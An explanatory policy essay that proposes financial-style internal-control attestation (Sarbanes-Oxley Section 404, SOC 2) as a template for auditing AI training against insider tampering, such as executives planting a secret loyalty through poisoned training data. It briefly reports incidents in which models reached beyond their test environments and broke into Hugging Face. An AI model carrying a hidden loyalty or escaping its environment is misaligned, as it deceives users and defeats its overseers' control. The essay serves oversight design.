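# Sarbanes-Oxley and SOC 2 internal-control attestation as a template for auditing AI training

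## How internal-control attestation works

AI developers train a model by running code over very large collections of data. The work can take months, and hardly anyone outside the company sees it. It is vulnerable to insider tampering, in which someone with legitimate access makes an unauthorised change to training in order to alter what the model does or whom it serves. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe the worst case, a model with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. They think leaders within AI projects pose a greater risk than government officials or foreign adversaries, because a chief executive could direct the company's own AI systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models without any other human knowing. They wrote in April 2025 about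 systems much more capable than those of the day, and they expected such a loyalty to be very hard to detect. They therefore advise developers to scrutinise the training data and code as well as the model.

Accountants have long worked on a version of this problem, because shareholders cannot watch a company's bookkeeping and the people who keep the books are best placed to falsify them. The usual remedy starts with internal controls, which are procedures that prevent errors and unauthorised acts or detect them in time to correct them. Examples are a second signature on large payments and a monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement. The company's leaders then make a written claim, called the management assertion, that specific controls exist and meet specific criteria. The criteria are published, so the company cannot invent its own standard. The final step is attestation,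 in which an independent accountant examines the assertion, for which management remains responsible, and reports on it.

When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for views on AI accountability, the accounting firm PwC, which sells audits, urged policymakers to treat financial reporting as the "gold standard". NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) also reports a more specific suggestion from the comments, that public companies working on AI assess their internal controls over AI risk management every year and that auditors attest to the assessment. An audit of this kind aimed at insider tampering would examine training controls, meaning internal controls on AI training data, training code, training runs or the approvals for them. It could follow the pattern of attestation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which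 governs controls over public companies' accounts, or of SOC 2, a voluntary report on controls over computer systems.

### Enron, WorldCom and the Act

Enron, an energy trader, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after revelations that it had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its own chief financial officer. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling Enron consulting work. In June 2002 WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company, admitted that it had booked about $3.8 billion of operating costs as investment, which turned losses into profits. Senior finance staff had made the entries in the general ledger after the quarter closed, without supporting documents, and WorldCom's internal auditors found them.

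WorldCom is the closer precedent for insider tampering because employees who were authorized to use the ledger changed it on their superiors' instructions. Auditors call this management override, meaning that senior people bypass controls that bind everyone else.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks of WorldCom's admission. Public companies had been legally required to keep internal accounting controls since 1977, and Cunningham (2025) points out in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had already begun to tighten financial reporting rules during the 1990s. The Act newly required executives to vouch for the controls in public and companies to pay an outsider to check them. Four of its provisions matter here.

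Under Section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer each certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have read it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls, so they cannot later claim that the bookkeeping was someone else's job. They state that they have evaluated the controls and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and about any fraud by people with a significant role in the controls.

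Section 906 requires a second certificate, backed by criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short of the law's requirements risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years. The certificate covers the report and the company's financial condition but not the state of its controls, so Section 906 does not directly punish an officer for falsely claiming that the controls work.

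Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the controls meant to keep a company's published accounts free of material error. An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Section 404(a) requires management to maintain these controls and publish a written assessment of their effectiveness in the annual report. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Cunningham, a corporate-governance scholar who wants Congress to narrow the 404(b) duty, still calls these requirements "by far the most consequential provisions" of the Act.

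Most public companies are not required to have a 404(b) audit. The requirement currently applies, roughly, to companies with a public float (the value of stock held by outside shareholders) of at least $75 million and annual revenue of at least $100 million. Companies with a public float above $700 million need the audit regardless of revenue. Newly listed "emerging growth companies" are exempt for up to five years. None of Section 404 applies to privately held companies with no SEC reporting duties.

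The number of companies that need an auditor's attestation may soon fall much further. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to require attestation only for "large accelerated filers" and to raise the threshold for that status from $700 million to $2 billion of public float, which a company would have to exceed two years in a row (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). Management at all other companies would still have to make its own assessment. About 60% of the companies now subject to the auditor's attestation would become exempt, according to *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, 2026). The law professor Georgiev (2026), in a letter asking the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form, puts the number at about 1,600 companies. The SEC acknowledges in the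 same proposal, however, that attestation makes both the accounts and management's assessment more reliable.

Under the proposal, a listed company of any size, including an AI developer, would need sixty months of reporting history before it could be required to obtain an auditor's opinion on its internal controls. Georgiev gives the example of GE Vernova, an energy company with a public float of $144 billion, which now obtains such an opinion and would no longer have to. SEC staff were still holding meetings on the proposal on 9 November 2026 (SEC, *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations*, 2026).

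### The criteria: COSO

A claim that controls are "effective" means little until someone fixes what effective controls look like. Nearly all American companies use the *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, or COSO, a body that five accounting and finance associations set up in the 1980s. COSO divides internal control into five components:

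- the control environment, which includes the integrity of senior management and the independence of the board;
- risk assessment;
- control activities, such as approvals and reconciliations;
- information and communication;
- monitoring, by which the company checks that its other controls still work.

Seventeen broad principles expand on these. Under Principle 8, for instance, the organisation must consider the potential for fraud when it assesses risks, but it decides which frauds to consider and which countermeasures to use. A bank and a biscuit manufacturer can therefore use the same framework. COSO does not list required controls, so the auditor has to judge whether a particular company's choices satisfy the principles.

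### The audit under AS 2201

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under SEC oversight that registers audit firms, writes the standards they follow, inspects their work and can discipline them. Its standard for the 404(b) audit is *AS 2201*. The auditor must judge the controls by the same framework that management used, normally COSO, and must give an opinion on the controls themselves, not just on whether management assessed them sensibly.

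The auditor works from the top down, starting with the finished financial statements and the company's overall risks. Next come entity-level controls, which affect the company as a whole: top management's conduct, the audit committee's oversight, the internal audit department, and any controls over management override. The auditor then narrows the search to accounts and disclosures that could plausibly contain a material error, and for each one asks, in the PCAOB's words, "what could go wrong?" For example, a figure for money owed by customers might include sales that never took place or fail to allow for customers who will never pay.

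To find where such errors could enter, the auditor often performs a walkthrough, following a single transaction from its origin to the company's financial records. The auditor uses the same documents and software as the staff and questions the people who handle the transaction at each important step. A good walkthrough shows where a necessary control is missing. The auditor then chooses which controls to test. If two controls guard against the same error, testing one may be enough.

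Auditors assess each chosen control for design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would achieve its aim when carried out as described. Its operation is effective if staff carried it out as designed and the person responsible had the competence and authority to do so. For example, a rule that the finance director must approve large payments can be well designed but fail in operation because the director's assistant clicks the approval button. Staff also sometimes follow a procedure exactly for years even though it could never have caught the fraud it was meant to catch.

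The PCAOB ranks the evidence for these judgements, from weakest to strongest, as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. If a manager is supposed to review the monthly bank reconciliation, the auditor can ask the manager about the review, watch it, inspect past reconciliations for signs of it, or redo a reconciliation and see whether the result agrees. Inquiry alone is never enough, and the auditor needs more evidence for riskier controls. Concluding that a control has failed ordinarily takes less evidence than concluding that it works.

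For a control that operates many times a year, the auditor usually tests only a sample from the population, which is the full list of events, such as every payment or code change in the year. A deviation is a tested instance in which staff did not carry out the control as designed. A control can still be effective despite a deviation. The PCAOB allows for some deviations because ICFR is meant to provide only reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor gives an opinion with the same level of confidence.

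A material weakness is a control failure serious enough to create a reasonable possibility that a material error will go uncaught. A single material weakness obliges the auditor to give an adverse opinion, which is a published conclusion that the company did not maintain effective ICFR. This applies even if the accounts are correct, because the opinion concerns whether the controls could have let a material error through. If the company restricts the auditor's work, or its managers refuse to sign the written statements the auditor requires, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or resign from the engagement.

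The opinion covers the controls on a single date, the end of the financial year, but the auditor has to gather evidence from a long enough period before that date to tell whether they were working. The PCAOB also requires auditors to warn in the report that controls may become inadequate later as conditions change.

Internal-control attestation does not replace the ordinary audit of the accounts. The same firm does both, and the audit of the accounts relies on substantive tests. A substantive test directly checks the end product, such as an account balance, rather than the controls that produced it. (For AI, the end product would be the finished model.) A common example is writing to customers to confirm what they owe. The PCAOB requires substantive tests of every important claim in the accounts, however good the controls appear. It also bars auditors from inferring that a particular control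 works because they found no errors in the balances; they have to test the control directly. Cunningham stresses that a company can have effective controls and still publish materially wrong accounts.

The PCAOB also acknowledges that collusion among staff and override by management can both defeat internal controls, and that safeguards can reduce this risk but not remove it. The remaining risk may be tolerable for most frauds in most companies, but it is more serious in AI training, where Davidson and colleagues expect the greatest danger to come from the project's leaders.

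### SOC 2

Sarbanes-Oxley concerns financial accounts. An American company that wants to know whether its cloud provider keeps data safe usually relies on a SOC 2 report (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, created the format, and accountants prepare the reports under its attestation standards. No statute requires a SOC 2 report. A firm that handles other people's data typically commissions one because its customers ask for it and because one audit is cheaper than letting every customer send its own inspectors.

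The AICPA also publishes the criteria, which it sorts into five trust services categories. Security covers protection against unauthorised access, and in practice it is the core of every report. Availability covers whether the system is up when customers need it. Processing integrity covers whether the system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation. Confidentiality covers information that the firm has promised to protect, and privacy covers personal information. The firm chooses which categories to include besides security. Processing integrity comes closest to checking whether somebody altered a computation, but a firm can leave it out and still hold a valid report.

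Most organisations show their SOC 2 reports only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit of about thirty people that studies catastrophic risks from AI systems, has put one online. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) concerns the platform on which it runs its tests of AI models, and it has the standard parts:

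- the auditor's report, in which the accounting firm Insight Assurance explains what it examined and gives its opinion;
- METR's management assertion, barely a page long;
- METR's description of the system, including its software, staff, data, procedures and boundaries;
- the criteria, with the controls that METR says meet each of them.

METR chose only the security category. Its criteria include all seventeen COSO principles, so SOC 2 and Sarbanes-Oxley audits partly share a basis. The category adds more technical criteria in areas such as system access, detection of security events and software changes. The audit's limits deserve as much attention as the controls. METR left developers' test environments out of scope. It also rents its servers from Amazon Web Services, and Insight Assurance did not examine Amazon's controls; the auditor's opinion assumes that Amazon applied them.

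SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one date. A Type 2 report covers design and operation over a period, commonly between three and twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests of each control with any deviations. METR's report is a Type 1. Insight Assurance concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed on 1 August 2025 to give reasonable assurance of meeting its commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The examination did not cover whether they did. The PCAOB likewise says, in its guidance on relying on reports about outside service providers, that a report without tests of controls is no evidence of operating effectiveness. Anyone offered a SOC 2 report as proof that a company's safeguards work should check its type first.

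| | Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who requires it | Federal law: an assessment by management at public companies, plus an auditor's attestation at the larger ones | No law; customers often insist on it |
| Who reads it | Anyone, since it appears in the annual report | Mainly customers, business partners and regulators, often under a confidentiality agreement |
| What management asserts | ICFR was effective at the end of the financial year | The system description is fair and the controls suit the chosen criteria (Type 1), and the controls also operated effectively over a period (Type 2) |
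| Who supervises the auditor | The PCAOB, under the SEC | State licensing boards and the profession's own peer review |
| What follows from failure | A public adverse opinion and possible SEC action; criminal penalties if officers knowingly certify false reports | A qualified or adverse opinion, and perhaps lost customers or contract claims |

The two procedures share a logic but differ greatly in force. A chief executive signs under Sarbanes-Oxley by name and under threat of prosecution. METR's assertion ends with the organisation's name, and the main sanction behind an assertion of this kind is commercial.

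### Following one control through the audit

Approval of new user accounts is one of the most ordinary controls. It matters in both kinds of audit because anyone who wants to falsify a ledger or alter a set of training data needs access to it.

The risk is that someone obtains an account they should not have, or one with more power than their job requires. SOC 2 criterion CC6.2 requires an organisation to register and authorise new users before it issues credentials and grants access, and to remove credentials when the authorisation ends. METR lists five controls under this criterion. Four are quarterly reviews of who has access, rules on passwords and other authentication, checklists for departing staff, and access according to job role. Only the fifth, a policy that documents the requirements for adding, changing and removing users, deals directly with the approval of new accounts. An auditor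 would have to read that policy to learn who approves what.

Suppose another company's policy is that an administrator opens an account for a new employee only after the employee's manager files a request and the person responsible for the system approves it. Management asserts that this control exists and, together with others, meets the criterion.

To test the design, the auditor reads the policy, interviews the people involved and walks one real request through from start to finish, mainly to find out what happens if someone skips a step. If the software refuses to create an account without a recorded approval, the control prevents unauthorised accounts. If the administrator can create one anyway, the company needs a second control to detect accounts created without approval. For example, someone who cannot create accounts could compare new accounts with approved requests each week. Without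 that second control, the auditor may well find the design deficient, and testing whether staff usually follow the policy would not correct the deficiency.

Suppose the company does make the weekly comparison and the design passes. For a Type 2 report, the auditor now needs a list of every account opened during the period, called the population. The list should come from the system that holds the accounts, because the file of approved requests would omit any account opened without approval. For each account in a sample from this list, the auditor looks for the approval, checks that it came before the account was opened, confirms that the approver had the authority at the time, and compares the access requested with the access granted. The auditor might also use re-performance, independently working out from the employee's job description which access the policy allowed. The auditor needs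 to test the weekly comparison separately.

In one case an administrator opened the account on a Monday but the approval arrived on Wednesday, which is a deviation. The auditor finds out how it happened, considers whether it was an isolated mistake or a regular practice, and probably looks at more accounts. A Type 2 report lists the deviation beside the test that revealed it, where customers can see it. The overall opinion may remain favourable if the weekly comparison caught the early account and the criterion was still met. If the comparison had also lapsed and several accounts had no approval, the auditor would likely qualify the opinion, which means it is favourable except for a stated failure.

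In a Sarbanes-Oxley audit the tests would be much the same, but the auditor would judge the failure by what the account allowed its holder to do. An unapproved account that can only read the staff directory is unlikely to lead to an error in the financial statements. But if the account can post entries to the general ledger, and there is a reasonable possibility that its holder could have introduced a material misstatement without another control catching it in time, the company has a material weakness. The auditor must then issue an adverse opinion on internal control, even if the holder never logged in.

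## Fixing the claim, the criteria and the scope

The auditor who found the unapproved account started with a criterion published by the AICPA, management's written claim to meet it, and a shared understanding of which system the claim covered. An auditor looking for insider tampering at an AI developer would have to settle most of this first. An act of the Illinois legislature and an agreement between six companies and the White House both call for outside audits of AI companies. Both use the vocabulary of internal control, but neither was written mainly to address tampering by staff.

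### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each "large frontier developer" to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. A large frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

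Section 10 requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the measures taken in response, the use of outside assessors and the company's internal governance. The legislature chose the topics but left most of the content to the developer, so the developer writes many of the criteria by which the auditor will judge it. Companies using COSO also choose their own controls, but they cannot change its seventeen principles, whereas an Illinois developer can change its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

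The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Auditors keep working papers so that a reviewer can check how they reached their opinion, and strict limits on notes could leave the reviewer little to check.

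The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with explanations and recommendations;
- a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to run them;
- the audit's methods, the kind of information examined, the people involved and their conflicts of interest;
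- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

The signature requirement is stricter than the federal one, since an accounting firm signs a Sarbanes-Oxley opinion in the firm's name. But Sarbanes-Oxley also requires signatures from the company, whereas SB 315 does not require anyone in management to assert that the controls work. From 2027 the developer must file an annual disclosure statement, but this covers only its names, addresses, main owners and contact people.

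An auditor can work without an assertion from the company, because the AICPA's attestation standards allow a "direct examination", in which the practitioner measures the subject against the criteria without one. But SB 315 gives up a signed statement from the company's leaders that they have not bypassed the controls and know of nobody who has, which is a serious loss if the leaders are the people most likely to bypass them.

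As a partial substitute, the act bans a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. These penalties fall on the developer, whereas an executive who wilfully signs a false Sarbanes-Oxley certificate can go to prison.

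The act also does not define "internal controls" or "material deviations", two of its main terms, and its only example of an internal control concerns senior personnel. It tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the standards for auditing financial statements. The AICPA's attestation standards, which Insight Assurance used when it examined METR, fit a claim about AI safety much better. A sensible auditor would probably treat them as "best practices", but the act does not require this.

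#### Does the audit reach training?

The framework must describe the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by internal or external parties. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Because the provision includes internal parties, it clearly covers an employee who edits a stored file of weights without authorization.

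The act is less clear about an employee who slips a few documents into the training data, because the weights then change during a training run that the company approved. A lawyer could call this an unauthorised modification by indirect means. The developer could reply that the run was authorised and that choosing data is not a matter of cybersecurity. Both readings seem tenable, so an auditor who wanted to test controls over training data could not be sure that the act required such tests.

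The rest of the framework concerns "catastrophic risk", and a secret loyalty does not clearly fit the definition. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and the model brings it about in one of a few listed ways. One of these is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that secretly obeys the developer's chief executive is arguably still under the developer's control. It does evade the control of its users, which may be enough, but a developer writing its framework could easily overlook the case.

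Incident reporting has a similar gap. An unauthorised change to the weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers tampering before anyone is harmed need not report it under that heading. The act's whistleblower section protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. An engineer who prepares training data and notices an unexplained file might not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law would still apply.

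SB 315 does not require a developer to write its training controls into its framework, but a developer could close much of the gap by doing so voluntarily. Section 10 would then require it to follow those controls, and the auditor would have to report material deviations. The ban on false statements would cover what the company said about the controls.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a two-page agreement with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), which quotes much of the text, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term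 for AI.

The accord is voluntary. Trump described it as "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the government announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", even though the agreement depends partly on outside auditors.

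Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits", which closely resemble those at a listed company. The September text set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer of the accord | Agreed deadline | Closest counterpart under Sarbanes-Oxley |
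|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop models from hacking | Roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Management's duty under Section 404(a) to maintain ICFR |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 | The internal audit department, and COSO's monitoring component |
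| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | The auditor's attestation under Section 404(b) |
| An independent board committee that receives reports and oversees repairs | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | The board's audit committee |

The executives signed the accord personally, much as a chief executive signs a Section 302 certificate, but they promised to build controls, whereas the certificate states that the controls exist and that the signatory has evaluated them. An auditor can test a statement about the present or the past, but can test a promise only once the company claims to have kept it, and none of the four layers requires that claim.

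There are no common criteria either, because the standards due in January are each company's own "internal" ones. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, so common criteria may follow, but they would be writing those criteria for themselves.

Under the timetable, the companies also hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company meets the January deadline and its auditor then wants at least three months of evidence, as in a short Type 2 examination, the auditor could hardly reach a conclusion on operating effectiveness before May 2027. An earlier report would have to concentrate on the design of the controls.

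Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee. Unlike Section 404, the four layers do not require the findings to be published, although the accord presents the layers as a way to give the public confidence.

For insider tampering, the biggest difference is what the controls cover. The accord says companies should monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training, but it does not mention protecting the training process from the company's own staff. This emphasis followed a series of incidents, recounted by Mascellino, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments. Monitoring a model's alignment during training might reveal a secret loyalty if someone looked for one, but a company could keep every promise in the accord without recording who changed the training data.

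### Federal bills

Congress has passed no equivalent, but *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the US House of Representatives, defines an "audit and assessment" as a review by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the relevant sections of the law, and whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation were adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

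The second task would go further than the Illinois compliance audit, since a developer can faithfully follow a weak framework. Licensing would also give the government some control over the auditors, as the PCAOB's registration system does in finance. But the definition does not mention a management assertion or the integrity of training.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a later House bill which its sponsors have since revised, would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Its full name includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting", but an evaluation may examine only the finished model, so a law that calls for evaluations does not necessarily call for an audit of the controls over the model's training.

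Federal action could also change what developers must do in Illinois, because SB 315 lets them comply instead with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state designates as substantially equivalent. The federal instrument must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, under requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. It does not have to cover internal controls by name, so a developer might be able to avoid the Illinois assessment of internal controls if the state read the provision narrowly.

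### What a SOC 2 boundary leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for one kind of control audit, and both advertise the resulting SOC 2 Type 2 reports on their trust pages. Such a report covers training only if the system description includes the place where training happens, and it covers processing integrity only if the company chose that category. Readers can't tell either from a SOC 2 badge on a website. They need the description and the list of categories, which are usually confidential.

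METR's public report shows how a company sets the scope. For its testing platform, the scope includes the points where users connect, the machines that run the tests, the stored logs and results, the service that passes requests to AI models, and a web viewer. It also includes the pipelines that deploy new code, the management of passwords and keys, and the alerts. It excludes developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts.

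This kind of boundary makes sense for METR because code written in a sandbox can affect the platform only after passing through a pipeline, which is in scope. But at an AI developer, staff train the models on the research cluster. If a developer copied METR's exclusion and classed that cluster as non-production, its auditor could examine the entire service that customers use without seeing any training runs.

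SOC 2 narrows the examination in a second way, because the auditor asks whether the controls would achieve the company's own "service commitments and system requirements". METR lists six security commitments, which cover user access, intrusion detection, vulnerability scans, incident procedures, encryption, and the retention and disposal of data. None covers the correctness of the test results that the platform exists to produce. An outsider who broke in and altered a result would defeat several of the commitments, but a researcher with proper access might alter one without defeating any. Similarly, if a developer has never promised anyone an untampered model, its SOC 2 auditor has no such promise to test.

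METR excludes the controls of its supplier Amazon, which auditors call the carve-out method, but still reviews Amazon's own attestation reports at least once a year. A developer could reasonably do the same for the locks and guards at a rented data centre. Carving out a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples would be much harder to justify, because that contractor is choosing what the model learns. For suppliers of that kind, a claim about training would need the inclusive method, which SOC 2 also permits and in which the auditor examines the supplier's relevant controls too.

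The boundary also has to include earlier models. Developers use existing models to write and grade training data for new ones, and Davidson and colleagues fear that a loyalty could pass from one generation to the next through that data. A claim that started with the final training run would miss this. But each earlier model had its own predecessors, some of which predate any serious controls. Accountants face a similar problem when they audit a company for the first time and have to decide how far to trust last year's closing balances. A developer would probably have to name a starting model, admit that it cannot vouch for that model's history, and rely on testing that model directly.

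The boundary must also include executives. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns, which went unheeded, months before the company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which then took place without adequate security checks. This shows how pressure from executives can weaken a safeguard, though nobody has suggested that it was tampering. A claim that covered only engineers would not cover that pressure.

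Finally, the dates in the claim should suit how quickly the product changes. METR's managers signed their assertion on 16 December 2025, but it described controls as of 1 August. That gap of four and a half months matters little for a platform that changes slowly, but a developer could release a model, and perhaps replace it, in that time. An assertion about training should therefore name a specific model version and cover the whole period in which staff could have altered it.

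### Criteria for using AI and for making it

Accounting bodies have started to write about AI, mainly for organisations that use it. COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI helps companies apply COSO's internal control framework when they use such tools in their operations and reporting. It would help, for example, a manufacturer that lets a chatbot draft ledger entries. The manufacturer's controls might include a human check of each entry, but they would not cover how the developer trained the chatbot.

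The AICPA has a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. AIUC also publishes a standard, AIUC-1, for businesses that sell or deploy agents and want to show customers that they have dealt with risks such as leaked data and harmful actions. The standard is closer to the product than COSO's guidance, but it still covers agents in use. A company can build a well-behaved agent on another company's model without knowing who approved the model's training data.

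The older SOC 2 criteria may be more useful here. Security criterion CC8.1 requires an organisation to authorise, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. An auditor could apply this requirement to a training dataset almost as written. The SOC 2 format also allows a developer to name its training environment as the system, choose processing integrity as well as security, and commission a Type 2 report.

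The result would be better than anything SB 315 or the accord now requires, but these criteria are general. They refer back to the organisation's own objectives, which a chief executive has a large say in setting. Criteria for training would have to explicitly cover changes that leaders request, hidden aims, and data that other models produce.

### A specimen assertion

Suppose that suitable criteria existed. Management's claim about one model might then read:

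> We, the chief executive and the head of training, are responsible for the training controls over [model and version]. Those controls met the criteria in [published document], in design and in operation, from [the day we began to collect its training data] to [the day we released it]. They gave reasonable assurance that nobody changed the training data, training code, training runs or weights without prior approval from an authorised person who had not proposed the change. Nobody, including us, had the authority to approve a change meant to make the model depart from its published specification or secretly serve any person or group. This claim covers every run that contributed to the released weights, every model since [starting model] that wrote or graded training data, and every employee, contractor and AI agent with access. It excludes the physical security of rented data centres, for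 which we rely on [supplier's report]. We treat a control failure as material if there is a reasonable possibility that someone could have used it to change whom the model serves or what it conceals from users, however small the change. Neither of us has bypassed these controls, and we have told the auditor about every known or suspected case in which anyone did.

The claim would be nearly worthless without the sentence about approvals, which is its least conventional part. In most control systems, a change is authorised if the right person approved it. By that definition, a chief executive who orders a secret loyalty and signs the form has authorised it. Finance avoids this problem because accounting rules come from outside the company, and no executive has the authority to record a cost as an investment. A published specification of how the model should behave, such as those OpenAI and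 Anthropic already publish, could play a similar role.

A specification is a weaker standard for an audit than accounting rules, since the company can amend it. But amending it publicly to permit a secret loyalty in the model would reveal that loyalty. Vagueness is a bigger worry, because if the specification requires only that the model be helpful and safe, an auditor will struggle to show that any particular change departs from it.

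In the claim, management gives reasonable assurance about what the controls achieved. It does not guarantee that nobody tampered with the model, and could not honestly do so. Financial audits make a similar distinction, with an opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) that is separate from the opinion on the accounts. Readers will be tempted to take the claim as a guarantee against tampering, especially if the company puts the auditor's conclusion in a press release.

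A signature alone would not stop someone prepared to corrupt a model, because they would also be prepared to sign a false statement. It would still affect other people. A head of training who knew of an override would have to join in the lie or refuse to sign, and engineers who saw the published claim would know it was false. The threat of punishment would be much weaker than in finance. A developer in Illinois that had put its training controls into its framework could face a civil penalty for a false assertion, but no law reviewed here would send the signatories to prison for it.

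### What "material" could mean

Insight Assurance's opinion on METR applies "in all material respects" but gives no figure for what counts as material. Auditors of financial statements often start with a rule of thumb, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, and adjust it. But the SEC's staff warned in 1999 that a percentage alone could not determine whether a misstatement was material. A small misstatement may be material if it turns a loss into a profit or conceals an unlawful transaction.

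The obvious numerical substitutes work badly for training. The share of training data that somebody altered is a poor measure because a few hundred documents among billions may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Computing power is also a poor measure, because a final round of fine-tuning that uses little of it can change a model's behaviour more than weeks of earlier training. The figures in SB 315, 50 people and $1 billion, help identify which outcomes matter, but an auditor who finds an unexplained file in a dataset cannot convert it into expected deaths or dollars.

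The specimen therefore judges materiality by the kind of change a failure could allow. Suppose an engineer repairs a corrupted file of recipes without the required second approval. The system has recorded the exact change, and a colleague can confirm afterwards that it was harmless. This is a deviation, but probably not a material one on its own. Now suppose a vice-president's account can add examples to the fine-tuning data without anyone else seeing them. This failure is material even though the vice-president has never used the power, just as an unapproved ledger account can be material when nobody has used it.

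Intent should count as well. The PCAOB treats any fraud by senior management as a sign of material weakness, even if the sum is trivial, because the fraud casts doubt on everything else those managers control. Auditors of AI training should treat a deliberate and concealed change to training by a senior person the same way, whatever its apparent effect on the model.

Under this approach, if nearly any access to training data could in theory change whom a model serves, nearly every lapse becomes material, and readers will learn to ignore adverse opinions. The "reasonable possibility" standard therefore has to exclude lapses whose effect is only theoretical. To apply it, the auditor would consider whether another control would have caught the change in time, and would need technical advice on whether a change of that type could plausibly have had the effect.

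Materiality also depends on who is reading. Securities law refers to a reasonable investor. METR's report is intended for its users, business partners and regulators who understand the service and the limits of internal control. An assertion about a widely used model would have a much more varied audience. A defence ministry might reject a model over a slight bias in how it treats its developer's orders, while a translation agency might never notice the bias. If the developer sells to both, the ministry's needs should probably set the standard, because the agency loses nothing if the standard is stricter than it needs.

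### The objection that no standards exist

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, opposed SB 315 partly because, it argued, no auditing standards for this work exist yet. This objection conflates examination standards with criteria, which accountants treat separately. Examination standards cover how the auditor plans, gathers evidence, documents the work and reports, while criteria define what the company should have achieved.

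Standards of the first sort do exist. The AICPA wrote its attestation standards for a wide range of subjects, and Insight Assurance could use them to examine a platform for testing AI models. They would work equally well for a claim about training. But they also require suitable criteria, meaning ones that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. NetChoice has a point here, because no accounting body has published criteria designed for training controls. Two competent auditors could examine the same developer under SB 315 and disagree because they had different ideas of what "internal controls" should include, so customers could not safely compare their reports.

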